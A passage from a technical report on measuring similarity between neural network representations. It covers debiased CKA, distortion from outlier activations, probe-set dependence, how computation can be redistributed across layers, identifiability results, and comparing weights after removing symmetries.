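For a model 4,096 wide, this predicts that unrelated random activations will score 0.95 with 200 inputs, 0.80 with 1,000, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. Real activations are usually less affected because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The same derivation applies to them if d is replaced by an effective dimension called the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. With an effective dimension of 50, unrelated activations on 200 inputs would score about 0.20.

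The bias also depends on the widths of the two layers. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices of between 10 and 250,000 columns. According to an approximation they cite, the expected score is 0.07 for the narrowest and 0.71 for the widest. Someone searching for the layer that best matches a given one could therefore end up choosing the widest. Murphy and colleagues also compared image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 images. Shuffling the scans, so that each image was paired with the response to a different one, barely lowered the ordinary CKA score.

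The remedy is to leave out the diagonals. Let K and L be the two tables of dot products, K̃ and L̃ the same tables with zeros on the diagonal, and **1** a column of ones. An estimator by Song and colleagues, which Kornblith and colleagues adopted in a later version of their paper, is

H(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀK̃L̃**1** / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

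The first term multiplies the tables entry by entry and sums the results. The other two do the work of centring. Debiased CKA is then

H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L))

Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, and for unrelated activations it falls near zero, sometimes slightly below. It was 0.001 in Tang and colleagues' example. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, a 2020 paper on image classifiers, uses the same estimator to calculate CKA in small batches, which avoids holding a whole dataset's activations in memory.

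Debiased CKA is still not exactly unbiased. H is correct on average, but CKA is a ratio of H values, and such a ratio is generally not correct on average. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator. With few samples, errors in both the numerator and the denominator affect the score. In that paper's comparisons of monkey brain recordings and models, a distance without the denominator ordered the pairs more accurately than CKA, especially with little data.

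The estimator also assumes that the researcher has recorded every neuron. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the estimator can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly aligned representations when only a sample of the neurons is recorded. This matters mostly for brains, since a researcher can record every neuron in a transformer layer.

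Randomly shuffling one network's rows provides a check that needs no special formula. If the score stays high, it doesn't come from how the networks treat particular inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses shuffled scores to calibrate the original score. The calibrated scores closely match debiased CKA, and the method extends to measures for which nobody has derived a correction. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports debiased scores of at most 0.00054 after shuffling, using 25,000 inputs and layers 1,024 or 2,048 wide.

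The bias from small samples can be corrected, but it doesn't account for all the similarity that researchers find. In tests by Tang and colleagues, debiased scores between unrelated language models still ranged from 0.61 to 0.80.

### Directions and inputs that dominate the score

Linear CKA weights each direction by its variance, so a single high-variance direction can largely determine the score. Suppose two networks each have 2,000 uncorrelated coordinates, one of which is shared and the rest unrelated between the networks. If all the variances are equal, CKA is 0.0005. If the shared coordinate has ten times the standard deviation of the others, CKA is 0.83, and at twenty times it is 0.99. These values assume unlimited data, so neither debiasing nor a larger probe set would change them.

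CKA can miss the loss of information in low-variance directions. Davari and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues in which removing such directions significantly reduced what a simple classifier could read from the activations but changed CKA little.

Their own main result concerns groups of inputs. Start with a centred set of activations, keep a fraction ρ of the points where they are, and move all the others a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original set and the altered copy tends to

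ρ / (1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

where m is the mean of the points that stayed put, x runs over all the original activations, and D is their participation ratio. When c is large, almost all the variance in the copy lies along one direction and records only which group a point belongs to. The limit measures how far the original activations were already arranged by that grouping. If the unmoved points average out close to the overall mean, it is near zero.

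Moving one activation far from the others can bring the similarity score close to zero. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, the formula gives a score that approaches 0.001 as the outlier moves away, although the other 9,999 activations are the same in both sets.

Davari and colleagues tested this on 20,000 artificial points, drawn equally from two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions. Moving one cube away from the other kept the arrangement inside each cube intact, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2. They then took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved the points of one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. The score dropped close to zero, though the same linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activation had a similar effect,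 but only when it was moved much farther.

A shift like this leaves a network's function unchanged if the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift. That condition is harder to meet in a transformer's residual stream, because every later layer takes input from the stream and a large component in an otherwise unused direction would make normalisation shrink everything else. The exception is the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in LayerNorm models, which no layer receives as input. The theorem about CKA still holds for transformers, but its most troubling application, changing the score a lot without changing the function, is harder to achieve.

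Further training can still change a network's CKA scores greatly with little effect on its accuracy. Davari and colleagues took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it to keep its outputs while matching a chosen table of CKA scores between its layers. Accuracy was 85.5% when they raised all the scores and 85.4% when they lowered them all. It was no lower than 85.3% even when they made the table look like a Christmas tree or a goblin. In the network with raised scores, training had moved a group of points from one class far from the others, much as in the theorem, though the training objective did not specify this.

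Networks with similar accuracy don't necessarily compute the same function, and these may well disagree on individual images. Researchers also had to train them to produce the misleading scores. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the transformations they study may not arise in many applications, and they caution mainly about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled.

### Very large activations in language models

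Language models develop dominant directions in ordinary training. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the mean absolute activation of every coordinate in five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each model, the largest of these means was 32 to 83 times the median. Linear CKA between the middle layers of two of the models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B, reached 0.99 and changed little when different middle layers were compared. The two models score 24.5% and 82.9%, respectively, on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

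When Yang and colleagues removed the largest 1% of coordinates, the best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth in both models, and the match between the last layers was only 0.38. Much of the original similarity had come from a few coordinates, though these may still matter to what the models do. In a separate experiment, training the smaller model to reproduce the larger one's activations made it worse at mathematics, and leaving the large coordinates out of the target made it worse still (it scored 5.6%, against 11.3% with them included).

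The problem is more serious in some models than in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but stay below about 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal directions account for 50–90% of the variance in those layers. In models without such activations, it takes hundreds of directions to account for that much.

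Many of these values belong to the first token of a text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds a layer at which that token's vector abruptly grows and becomes nearly the same for every text. Together with Davari and colleagues' theorem, this suggests that CKA could be misleadingly high or low. If both networks enlarge the first token's vector and the probe set includes that token, the rows in each network differ mainly in whether the token comes first, and CKA will be close to 1 regardless of how the networks treat the rest of the text. If only one network enlarges it, CKA can drop sharply.

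Changing the architecture may not remove the outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether they occur because the residual stream serves too many functions, by giving models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer. The outliers reappeared inside the new channel, again at the start token.

Some researchers therefore remove the dominant coordinates before calculating CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares a model's activations on clean and corrupted text after removing the five coordinates with the highest variance. This is reasonable when both sets of activations come from the same model. Between models, it sacrifices linear CKA's invariance to rotation, which is one of its advantages. Rotating the residual stream can spread a single large coordinate over thousands, so removing five would leave most of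 it in place. Removing the leading principal directions would avoid this problem, but researchers would still have to decide how many to remove.

### Which token to record

A text of 500 tokens gives 500 vectors per layer, and researchers may keep all of them, average them, or use only the last. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), which uses CKA to decide which layers of a model to merge, found that the better choice differed between models. After merging, the paper measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For Qwen2.5-7B, selecting layers by averaged vectors gave a perplexity of 26.65, compared with 36.83 for all tokens. For Mistral-7B, using all tokens was better, with 29.86 compared with 32.16 for averages. In Mistral, the top 5% of token positions held 68.4% of the variance across positions, compared with 14–16% in the other two models tested, and averaging removed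 this concentration. The paper attributes the concentration to Mistral's sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to nearby ones, but a single model isn't enough to confirm that.

Using only the last token excludes the first token's inflated activations for any prompt longer than one token, and it records the model just before it answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models this way. But each prompt then supplies one row instead of hundreds, which brings back the problem of small samples. Tang and colleagues point out that REEF, a method for detecting whether one language model derives from another, uses 200 prompts on models thousands of dimensions wide.

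### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two photographs of the same beach have similar pixels, and almost any network will give them similar activations in its early layers. A wide enough layer with random weights roughly preserves the dot products between its inputs, so two such layers produce similar tables of dot products and a high CKA score even though neither has been trained.

Davari and colleagues compared three image classifiers, one trained normally, one trained on random labels and one left untrained. CKA between their early layers was high, even though their filters looked completely different and a simple classifier trained on their activations was more accurate for some networks than for others. The effect also occurs in transformers, and debiasing doesn't remove it. Debiased CKA averaged 0.46 when Tang and colleagues gave seven language-model architectures random weights.

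*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a correction for similarities among the raw inputs. The method fits each network's table of similarities as a multiple of the table for the raw inputs, subtracts the fitted part, and compares the remainders. The corrected scores agreed better with how closely related two tasks were and correlated more strongly with accuracy on unfamiliar data. The method works best in shallow layers. In deeper layers, it may no longer be possible to separate out the inputs' structure and subtract it, so the paper suggests regressing out the previous layer's table instead.

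Whether to make this correction depends on the question. Two networks that both preserve the arrangement of their inputs are alike in that respect, and this similarity is a confounder only if the question is whether they learned the same thing in training.

### Whether rankings persist across datasets

Even if scores change with the probe set, pairs of models that are more similar than others on one dataset might remain so on another. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested this with 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. They calculated linear CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated these scores between datasets. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

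The paper describes the ordering as largely consistent in one place and concludes in another that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer". Both are defensible, because a correlation of 0.756 means that scores on one dataset account for somewhat over half of the variation in scores on another. This makes the scores useful for a broad ranking but unreliable for a claim about two particular models. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity changed little between datasets, and those in the middle changed most. Medical images and photographs of aircraft gave rankings unlike those from almost any other dataset.

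The models' training objective affected the consistency of their relative similarities more than their architecture or size did. Consistency was highest for models trained without labels and lowest for comparisons between models trained on labelled images and models trained on captioned images.

The link between similarity and accuracy also varied by dataset. On datasets confined to one domain, such as flowers, models with similar activations had similar accuracy. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar activations.

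There is less evidence for language models. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) calculated CKA for 23 open-weight models on encyclopedia text, two sets of mathematics problems and a set of questions about common misconceptions. Scores from the encyclopedia text and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agreed less well than the others.

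### When dependence on the inputs is appropriate

Potter and colleagues' main finding was that pairs of models with more similar activations on encyclopedia text cooperated better when they played games together. In a game where one model guesses the other's secret word from a hint, correct guesses rose by 66.2% between the lowest and the highest similarity observed. The association held after controlling for model size and differences in ability, and with debiased versions of CKA. Similarity on one set of inputs evidently carried some information about behaviour on quite different ones, which is a reason not to dismiss the scores. However, a correlation across model pairs doesn't show that the two models in any one pair work the same way.

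Activation similarity often should depend on the probe set. Suppose a company wants to replace a model that sorts its customers' emails with a cheaper one. How the two models treat chess problems is irrelevant, so the score should not take chess into account. Likewise, the units reading x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable on any set of inputs where the two coordinates are always equal.

Linear CKA has a definite value for a stated distribution of inputs, and a researcher estimates that value from a sample. Debiasing, shuffled controls and more inputs can correct errors in the estimate. Dominant directions and structure inherited from the inputs affect the value being estimated, so more data won't remove their influence, but a researcher can choose a different measure or preprocess the activations.

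No such remedy exists for inputs outside the distribution. If x₁ and x₂ agree on every email the company has received, the recorded activations don't show how the two units would respond to an email where x₁ and x₂ differ.

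## How one function can be divided among layers in different ways

Two networks can produce the same output on every input and still have different activations, because they can compute that output in different steps. In an example made up for this report, network A squares both coordinates of its input in layer 1, which gives (x₁², x₂²), and multiplies the squares in layer 2. Network B multiplies the coordinates in layer 1, which gives x₁x₂, and squares the product in layer 2. Both output x₁²x₂². The two networks can share an architecture, since squaring a number means multiplying it by itself.

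Suppose the coordinates of the probe inputs are independent and follow the standard Gaussian distribution. The covariance of x₁² and x₁x₂ is E[x₁³x₂] − E[x₁²]·E[x₁x₂]. Both terms are zero, because x₂ is independent of x₁ and averages zero. The same holds for x₂² and x₁x₂, so linear CKA between the two middle layers is 0, and so is CCA. If x₁ = x₂ on every probe input instead, all the values in both layers equal x₁² and linear CKA is 1. For Gaussian coordinates with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the score is

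CKA = 2√2 · ρ² / ((1 + ρ²) · √(1 + ρ⁴))

This gives 0.55 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.98 when ρ is 0.9. The outputs agree perfectly throughout.

No function converts the activations of either middle layer into those of the other. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same activations in A but give 1 and −1 in B. The inputs (2, 2) and (1, 4) both give 4 in B, but A maps them to (4, 4) and (1, 16). By contrast, the single-layer symmetries described earlier always change the activations by an invertible linear map. Even a measure that ignores all such maps would not detect the equivalence of A and B. Tensor similarity, the weight-based score of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, however, gives the pair a perfect 1.

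### Moving work along the residual stream

In a transformer, a computation can also move between layers because every layer adds its output to the same stream. Suppose that, in a model without normalisation, a neuron in layer 3 reads directions of the stream that nothing else writes to before layer 7, and no layer before layer 8 uses the neuron's result. Moving the neuron to layer 7 would leave the model's output the same for every input, but the stream would lack the neuron's result after layers 3 to 6.

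The neuron's computation can also be split between two layers. If layers 3 and 7 each contain a copy of the neuron with half the original outgoing weights, the residual stream carries half the result until layer 7 adds the rest. Without normalisation, this split is also exact under the same conditions, provided that layer 7 has a spare neuron.

A layer can even write something useless that a later layer removes. For ReLU and its smooth relative GELU, σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, as Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, point out. Two neurons are therefore enough to read a quantity from the stream and subtract it exactly. Suppose the stream has 100 uncorrelated directions of variance 1, and layer 3 writes an unrelated quantity of variance s² in a direction that no layer uses until layer 8 cancels it. Between those layers, linear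 CKA with the original network is

CKA = √(100 / (100 + s⁴))

A variance of 10 lowers the score to 0.71 and a variance of 100 lowers it to 0.10, but neither changes the network's output.

Normalisation generally makes all three changes inexact. RMSNorm divides the whole activation vector by its size, so a quantity that no layer reads still changes the scale of everything the layers do read. In the example, an unread quantity with a variance of 10 shrinks the other 100 directions by about 5%, and one with a variance of 100 shrinks them by about 29%. The exact factor usually differs between inputs, and then fixed weights can't undo it. A neuron moved from layer 3 to layer 7 has the same problem, because the normaliser divides its input by a different number there. LayerNorm has the same effect, except when the quantity lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), where later layers couldn't use it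 anyway.

Small quantities can therefore move between layers with little disturbance, but a quantity large enough to bring CKA near zero would also disturb every layer it passes before it is cancelled. Experiments would be needed to determine how much disturbance those layers can withstand.

If a layer's output matrices are zero, it adds nothing to the residual stream, so moving this idle layer preserves the model's function exactly, even with normalisation. For example, a model with two working layers, P and Q, and one idle layer computes the same function in the orders (P, Q, idle), (P, idle, Q) and (idle, P, Q). Shahverdi and colleagues give this as an example of how skip connections make a function's weights harder to determine. The activations don't change, but they appear at different layer numbers.

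### Neighbouring layers and the choice of pairs

The shared stream also makes layers look alike. Suppose A and B are residual networks whose streams carry k independent input coordinates of variance 1, including x₁ and x₂. After layer 1, A has added x₁² and x₂², each with variance 2, and B has added x₁x₂, with variance 1. Linear CKA between the two streams is then

CKA = k / √((k + 8)(k + 1))

The similarity score is 0.37 when the residual stream contains only x₁ and x₂, but 0.96 when it has 100 coordinates, even though the layers have added entirely different things.

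Neighbouring layers in one model are similar for the same reason. If every layer writes the same amount in directions no other layer uses, and the initial vector is small by comparison, linear CKA between the streams after layers l and m is √(l/m) for l < m. Layers 15 and 16 score 0.97, layers 29 and 30 score 0.98, and even layers 10 and 30 score 0.58. Trained layers don't write equal amounts and can overwrite what is already there, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Still, they show that a high score between neighbours needn't mean the later layer does little.

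When two models divide the same function among their layers differently, it is difficult to choose which layers to compare. Comparing layers at the same position or relative depth assumes that both models compute each result at the same point. If one model computes a result in layer 3 and the other in layer 7, the comparison shows a difference at layers 3 to 6 only because the second model computes the result later. A researcher can instead search for the best match for each layer. This allows for such delays, but it makes a high score by chance more likely, and it may match layer 5 to layer 20 and layer 6 to layer 4. Requiring the matches to stay in order prevents such crossings, but it doesn't help much when the candidates are nearly tied, as they are when the residual streams at neighbouring layers score 0.97 with each other.

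Recording what each layer adds, instead of the running total, removes the shared part. But if one model spreads a computation over two layers and the other does it all in one, the models then look different at both layers. A compromise is to compare the total that a block of layers adds. The change in the residual stream between the end of layer 2 and the end of layer 7 includes the delayed result in both models, whichever layer computed it.

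None of these choices would help with the original A and B, which have only one middle layer each. A block has to include both layers for the difference between A and B to disappear, and comparing blocks that large amounts to comparing the networks' outputs.

### Linear networks with the same function

For one simple class of networks, the whole set of alternatives is known. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two linear layers, which multiply an input by W₁ and then by W₂. Such a network can only compute a linear map, but it has a hidden layer whose activations one can compare. If X contains the training inputs as columns, the network minimises the squared error exactly when

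W₂W₁Σxx = Σyx

where Σxx averages the products of pairs of input coordinates and Σyx averages the products of target and input coordinates. The hidden layer must be at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower.

Many pairs W₁ and W₂ satisfy this equation. As with the values in an attention head, one can multiply W₁ by an invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse. The first layer can also pass on parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task if the second layer removes them. The extra information changes what the hidden layer contains, so even CCA can detect it.

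All these optimal networks agree on the training inputs but can differ on inputs that point in directions absent from the training data. The least-squares solutions, which minimize the norm of W₂W₁, agree on every input, yet their hidden activations on the training data can vary as much as those of optimal networks in general. Braun and colleagues illustrated this variation with a task that places items in a hierarchy. They chose optimal weights for which the items' hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant.

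Minimising ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² while solving the task leaves only rotations and reflections of the hidden layer free, as full weight decay would inside an attention head. The training data then determine the table of dot products, so linear CKA between two such networks is 1. Minimising ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² instead, which penalises large hidden activations rather than large input weights, also fixes the table, but generally to different values. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore score below 1 if one minimises the first quantity and the other minimises the second.

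Braun and colleagues then moved networks at random through the different sets of solutions and compared them along the way. With unrestricted least-squares solutions, the RSA score fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. How well linear regression predicted one hidden layer from another depended more on the type of solution than on whether the functions matched.

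Trained networks might still converge on one hidden geometry if training favours robustness to noise, but this depends on where the noise is added. Independent noise of variance σ² on the inputs adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss. This term depends only on the product of the matrices, so every least-squares solution is equally robust, whatever its hidden geometry. Error on a second dataset also depends only on the product. Suitably scaled noise on the weights instead adds a term proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², up to a constant, and only solutions with the data-determined geometry minimise it. A preference for small weights or for robustness to changes in the weights could therefore make hidden geometry informative, but good performance alone would not.

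Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different hidden activations. Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits. They then reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while keeping every predicted label on the training set. Matching labels does not make the functions identical, but they also preserved the function exactly by adding neurons with no outgoing effect, duplicating neurons or rescaling them. These changes could still remove the task's structure from the table of dot products. When noise was added to the weights, the enlarged or rescaled networks generally deteriorated faster than the originals. Networks with duplicated neurons deteriorated less than the other altered networks because the noise partly averaged out across the copies.

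The original network started from small weights, and its geometry reflected the digits. The analysis does not assume anything about how a network reached its solution, so it shows what is possible but not what training usually produces.

### When similar outputs imply similar activations

At the last layer of a language model, the output constrains the activations much more tightly. The model computes a vector f(x) from the text x and has a fixed vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The token's logit is their dot product, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Subtracting the log probability of a reference token y₀ gives

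log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If two models with M-dimensional last layers give the same probabilities for every text, the left side is the same in both. Taking M tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent gives M equations, enough to solve for one model's f(x) as a fixed linear function of the other's. The map is invertible as long as the difference vectors in both models span the whole space. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from this known result, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) derives a similar one that also allows for a constant shift. Two functionally identical language models would therefore have perfect CCA similarity at the last layer, though their linear CKA similarity could be lower.

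Trained models never match exactly, so Nielsen and colleagues studied models whose probabilities are only close. They measured closeness by KL divergence, the average log ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. They proved that the divergence can be arbitrarily small while the last layers remain far from any linear relation. In their construction, both models favour the same label for every input but arrange the other labels differently around it. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident, so the unlikely labels contribute less to the divergence, while the arrangement of f(x) does not change. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

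They saw something similar in two image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers, trained from different random starts. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and an average canonical correlation of 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is larger than at the start of the simulation. The classifiers are therefore better evidence that activations can differ between models with similar loss than between models with similar outputs. Two dimensions also crowd neighbouring classes together in a way that thousands of dimensions would not.

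Nielsen and colleagues also constructed a distance between distributions that does limit how much last layers can differ. It uses the variance of differences in log probability, so unlikely labels count too. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the model's width. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.0001 for a model 4,096 wide. The two classifiers had a distance of about 1.55, far above the threshold of 0.25 for two dimensions. In small synthetic tasks, wider networks had both closer distributions and more similar last layers, so the relationship may hold more broadly than the bound guarantees.

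In language, often only a few next tokens are plausible, and two models could agree on those while ranking the others differently. The theorem also covers only the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe the corresponding problem for earlier layers as open. Some restriction is necessary there, because networks A and B have equal outputs everywhere, yet their middle layers can have zero correlation.

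### Two meanings of "functional similarity"

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, while Braun and colleagues find that the same representation can support different functions. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because the two groups define the terms differently.

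Almudévar and Ortega call two layers representationally similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, and functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer. When the input determines the correct answer, information about the answer is also information about the input, so the first condition implies the second. Neither definition depends on what the rest of each network does with the information. Braun and colleagues use "function" to mean the map from inputs to outputs that the whole network computes, and "representation" to mean the geometry of its hidden layer.

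The table applies both sets of definitions to three pairs of networks. The second pair is network B and a copy that cubes x₁x₂ instead of squaring it. The third is a linear network and a copy in which an invertible matrix stretches the hidden layer unevenly and the next layer undoes the stretching.

| Pair | Function (Braun and colleagues) | Hidden geometry (Braun and colleagues) | Functional similarity (Almudévar and Ortega) | Representational similarity (Almudévar and Ortega) |
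|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | same | different | yes, for computing x₁²x₂² | no |
| B and the copy that cubes | different | same | yes, for every task | yes |
| Linear network and stretched copy | same | different | yes, for every task | yes |

The guarantee therefore concerns what someone could compute from a layer. Knowing whether two networks behave alike requires the whole-network definition, and the guarantee fails for the second pair under that definition.

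Almudévar and Ortega also define versions of both terms that restrict how the information can be extracted, for example to linear maps or rotations. If only rotations were allowed, the third pair would no longer count as representationally similar. Linear CKA closely tracks the version based on rotation and uniform scaling (R² = 0.937 on multilayer perceptrons), while SVCCA tracks it less well (0.650).

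The experiments covered 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. To measure functional similarity, the researchers fitted a map from one layer to the other, let the second network finish the computation from the mapped activations, and compared the resulting accuracy with that network's usual accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that the network kept more than 95% of its accuracy also approached 1. High similarity was therefore a good sign that the second network could use the first layer's information. Low similarity was weak evidence that it could not, because the second network also kept its accuracy in many pairs with low similarity. The study did not include transformers, and it compared only models trained on the same dataset.

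### Whether exact redistribution is rare

Networks A and B, and a transformer that writes a quantity only to delete it, may look contrived, and defenders of activation similarity can argue that such cases are rare. For typical weights, a network's function might determine its weights up to known symmetries. Two such networks with the same architecture and the same function would then divide the work among their layers in the same way. The networks' activations would match once a researcher had accounted for the symmetries, so any remaining difference would mean that the networks computed different functions.

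Shahverdi and colleagues define a network's weights as identifiable if all other weights that produce the same function differ from them only by symmetries between neighbouring layers. Each layer of the alternative network must undo the previous layer's transformation, perform the original layer's computation, and then apply a transformation of its own. If a network has inactive or duplicate neurons, its weights can also change in other ways without changing the function, so the definition applies only after the network is reduced to a smaller one. Shahverdi and colleagues conjecture that, for a broad class of nonlinear activation functions, every function a multilayer perceptron can compute has identifiable weights. Earlier work has proved this for the hyperbolic tangent, a family of sigmoid-like functions and sufficiently high powers.

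Low powers behave differently. The function x₁²x₂² is a product of four factors, x₁, x₁, x₂ and x₂, which networks A and B group differently. More generally, suppose a network multiplies pairs of linear functions in layer 1 and multiplies the two results in layer 2. Any product abcd that it computes can be grouped as (ab)(cd), (ac)(bd) or (ad)(bc), and for typical linear functions no linear map relates the three resulting middle layers. Redistribution is therefore usually possible in this tiny architecture. When many outputs share a middle layer, one regrouping would have to work for all of them, so exact alternatives should be much harder to find.

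With ReLU or GELU, two neurons can together pass a number through a layer unchanged, because σ(t) − σ(−t) = t. A network can therefore leave part of a computation to the next layer. Shahverdi and colleagues found evidence that trained networks do this. They trained small networks to reproduce photographs, with an added incentive to give mirrored outputs for mirrored inputs, and tested whether a linear map on the activations could reproduce the mirroring. After the first layer, the map's median error was 2.9% in a hyperbolic-tangent network and 40% in a GELU network, but the GELU network's error fell to 11% after the next linear layer. The GELU network also had many neurons whose incoming weights were the negative of another neuron's, as the identity requires. This property of the function was therefore much clearer across two layers than in the first alone. The task probably encouraged the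 network to pass numbers through unchanged, since doing so helps it reproduce its input.

In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) study ReLU networks without skip connections. They show that almost every architecture has a region of weight settings in which the function determines the weights, up to the usual reordering and rescaling of neurons. They also construct a region in which the weights can vary continuously, in ways beyond these symmetries, without changing the function, even though no neuron is superfluous. Both regions have positive volume, so neither case has probability zero. The theorems don't establish which region trained networks lie in.

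Skip connections can make typical weights easier to identify from a network's function. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) proves that in constant-width residual networks of any depth, with a typical polynomial activation of degree five or more, the function determines typical weights completely, including the order of the neurons. This is compatible with the idle layers that Shahverdi and colleagues mention, because a layer that adds exactly zero to its input is not typical. The theorem can't apply unchanged to transformers, because their neurons can be reordered without changing the function.

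Shahverdi and colleagues described the identifiability of deep softmax attention networks as an open problem. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) has since solved part of it, for networks that consist only of attention layers with one head each, no skip connections and no restriction on which tokens can attend to which. If two such networks with typical weights compute the same function, they have the same attention patterns in every layer, and their value matrices have the same combined effect. Konda leaves networks with several heads or with skip connections to future work, so the result does not yet cover any standard transformer.

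The proof uses inputs whose tokens are almost equal, such as m + εz and m − εz for small ε. A softmax layer shifts the average of these two tokens by an amount proportional to ε² and reduces their difference to order ε³. The second layer therefore shifts the average by order ε⁶, and the third by order ε¹⁸. Because each layer's contribution first appears at a different power of ε, one can recover the layers in turn.

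Weights that a function determines exactly can still have almost no measurable effect on it. If ε is 0.1, the same powers make the third layer's shift of the order of 10⁻¹⁸, too small to detect in ordinary computer arithmetic next to an average of normal size. Konda also tested a network in which only one number, in the last layer, was unknown. When he added noise with a standard deviation of 1.57 × 10⁻⁷ to the output, the typical error in estimating that number was larger than the number itself. These magnitudes don't carry over to transformers, because skip connections counteract the shrinking differences between tokens.

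Even a complete identifiability theorem for transformers would not apply to most comparisons that researchers make, because two separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs. A theorem about equal functions doesn't imply that nearly equal functions have nearly equal layers. For example, in a transformer with normalisation, moving a small result to a later layer changes the activations in between, but it also changes the function slightly, so it doesn't contradict such a theorem.

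Models of different depth have different architectures. A model with 32 layers can match one with 24 exactly if eight of its layers are idle, but there is no evident reason why training would leave them idle. Grillo and Montúfar show that most ReLU architectures also have a region of weight settings whose functions no shallower network with typical weights can compute. So when two models of different depth behave alike, the match is likely to be only approximate, with no natural one-to-one correspondence between their layers.

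## Comparing weights after removing their symmetries

A network's weights fix its output for every input, so comparing weights needn't depend on a probe set. The difficulty is that many different weights give the same function. The simplest comparison, matrix similarity, makes no allowance for this. It is the cosine similarity of two networks' weight matrices as they stand,

cos(W, W′) = ⟨W, W′⟩ / (‖W‖ · ‖W′‖)

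where ⟨W, W′⟩ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and sums the results.

Reordering an MLP's neurons doesn't change the function it computes, but it can reduce the matrix similarity between the old and new weights to almost zero. Shuffling 10,000 neurons at random leaves, on average, one of them in its old place. If the neurons' incoming weight vectors have equal lengths and are unrelated to one another, the similarity between the old and new first matrices is about 0.0001.

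Matrix similarity can also be too high. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that it counts large weights even when their effects cancel. For example, two neurons with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights together add nothing to an MLP's output. If two networks share such a pair, and the pair accounts for 99% of the sum of squared weights in each, their similarity is about 0.99 even when all their other weights are unrelated.

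### Aligning neurons and heads first

One remedy is to rearrange one network's weights to match the other's as closely as possible before comparing them. Researchers developed these methods largely to merge models, because averaging two networks' weights works poorly when, for example, neuron 17 computes something different in each. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) credits Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth et al., 2023) with practical algorithms for aligning independently trained networks.

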